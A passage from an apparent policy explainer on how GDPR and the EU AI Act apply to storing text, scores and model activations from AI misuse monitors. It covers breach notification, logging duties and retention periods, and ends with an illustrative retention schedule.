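Some holders keep activations without account numbers and can't tell which person the activations came from. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, these holders don't have to collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If a holder can show that it can't identify the person, the rights of access, correction and erasure don't apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible.

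Such information may be easy to supply for activations. The writer of the lithium question could send the holder the exact message and the time it was sent. The holder could then run the message through the model and look for the matching record, so it could no longer rely on Article 11 for that user. But many people might have asked the same question, and the writer's spouse could also send the holder the message and time. The holder would need some evidence that the person making the request wrote the message.

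Data covered by Article 11 is still personal data, so the duties on legal basis, security and storage limitation apply, as does the right to object.

### Treating leaked vectors as leaked text

Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. If someone steals personal data, Article 33 gives the controller 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk is high.

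Attackers can often rebuild short messages from their embeddings. If someone steals a database of these embeddings, the company that held it should normally assess the theft as if the thief had taken the messages, and tell users so. Reporting that the thief took only numbers would be misleading.

Companies don't have to inform individuals of a data breach if the stolen data was unintelligible to the thief, for example because of strong encryption. Embeddings from a public encoder don't meet that condition. Activations from a closed model come closer to meeting it, as long as the model's weights haven't leaked.

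The Commission's Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law, would limit notifications to high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours. According to White, the Council also wants companies to report through national portals instead of a single EU one.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

The AI Act requires logging for some AI systems, which seems to conflict with the GDPR's data minimisation duty to hold no more personal data than necessary. The strictest logging duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes these duties' delayed start dates partly to missing technical standards.

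| Type of system | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| The most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
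| Systems that could foreseeably generate the banned sexual images | Reasonable safeguards, which may include abuse detection | 2 December 2026 |

A high-risk system put on the market before its obligations start to apply is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A system meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

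The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisations that use it have to keep its logs for at least six months. This rule would apply if an employer used a language model to rank job applicants. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, so the rule won't apply to its misuse monitor.

The AI Act's logging rules conflict with the GDPR less than they appear to. The rule on what to record, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, covers events that make the system's functioning traceable. Logging a time, a score, a threshold and a version number can often provide that traceability without any activations. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, according to the text of the Act in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The Act therefore doesn't justify keeping everything,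 though a provider still can't cite data minimisation to delete the required logs after a week.

An investigator who suspects that a recruitment system treated applicants unfairly may need more than times and scores, but each extra detail logged about the applicants increases the harm from a leak. The provider has to decide in advance which questions investigators must be able to answer from the log.

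### Long or short retention

The best argument for long retention is that some harms are discovered late. An operator that deletes everything after 30 days can't find the early victims of a fraud that began months before anyone noticed it. Keeping records longer also lets outsiders check whether a monitor treated people fairly, and lets users challenge old decisions.

Opponents of long retention can argue that exposure grows quickly with the retention period. A service with a million exchanges a day would hold records of 30 million exchanges under a 30-day limit and 730 million under a two-year limit. At the sizes given earlier, one layer's activations would take up about 250 terabytes under the shorter limit and 6 petabytes under the longer one. Attacks improve while the data is stored, and courts can order a company to preserve or hand over what it holds. In 2025, a US court hearing the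 *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

The CJEU has repeatedly declined to accept that data should be kept because it might be useful. It held that SCHUFA couldn't keep records of people's release from their debts for three years when the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store data about everyone's communications for up to two years, partly because the law covered people with no link to crime. That case concerned a duty imposed by the state, but an archive of every user's activations raises a similar objection.

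A company may have good reason to keep data from a small number of confirmed incidents for a long time, but it has little reason to keep everyone else's messages that long. The argument for long retention applies mostly to text and scores, since old activations lose much of their value once the company replaces the model.

### An illustrative retention schedule

The periods below are illustrative, and no law or regulator prescribes them. They assume that the records contain account numbers, that the service isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and that the company keeps the text of flagged exchanges until a reviewer has decided. The last column covers a different message, which really did ask for help with a cyberattack.

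| Storage design | Lithium question, not flagged | Lithium question, flagged by mistake | Confirmed attack request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and discard | Nothing kept | Nothing kept after the reply is blocked | Nothing kept after the reply is blocked |
| Keep the score | 90 days | Delete when a reviewer clears it | 1 year |
| Keep activations for flagged exchanges | Nothing kept | Delete when a reviewer clears it, within 30 days | Activations 90 days, score 1 year |
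| Keep feature logs for all traffic | 30 days, if an Article 9 exception applies | Delete when a reviewer clears it, within 30 days | Feature log 90 days, score 1 year |
| Keep activations for all traffic | 30 days, if an Article 9 exception applies | Delete when a reviewer clears it, within 30 days | Activations 90 days, score 1 year |

The first design has no reviewer and suits a service that blocks replies but doesn't suspend accounts. In the second, the company keeps logs for 90 days so it can notice accounts that repeatedly set off the monitor, and keeps confirmed cases for a year to leave time for appeals. The last two designs are the hardest to justify, because the company would have to show that 30 days of text couldn't serve the same purpose, and most companies would struggle to find an Article 9 exception that covers all their users.

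The company should count the deletion deadline from when the user sends the message and apply it to every copy, including backups and research sets. If a lawsuit or an open appeal requires a longer period, the company should extend the deadline only for the records involved.
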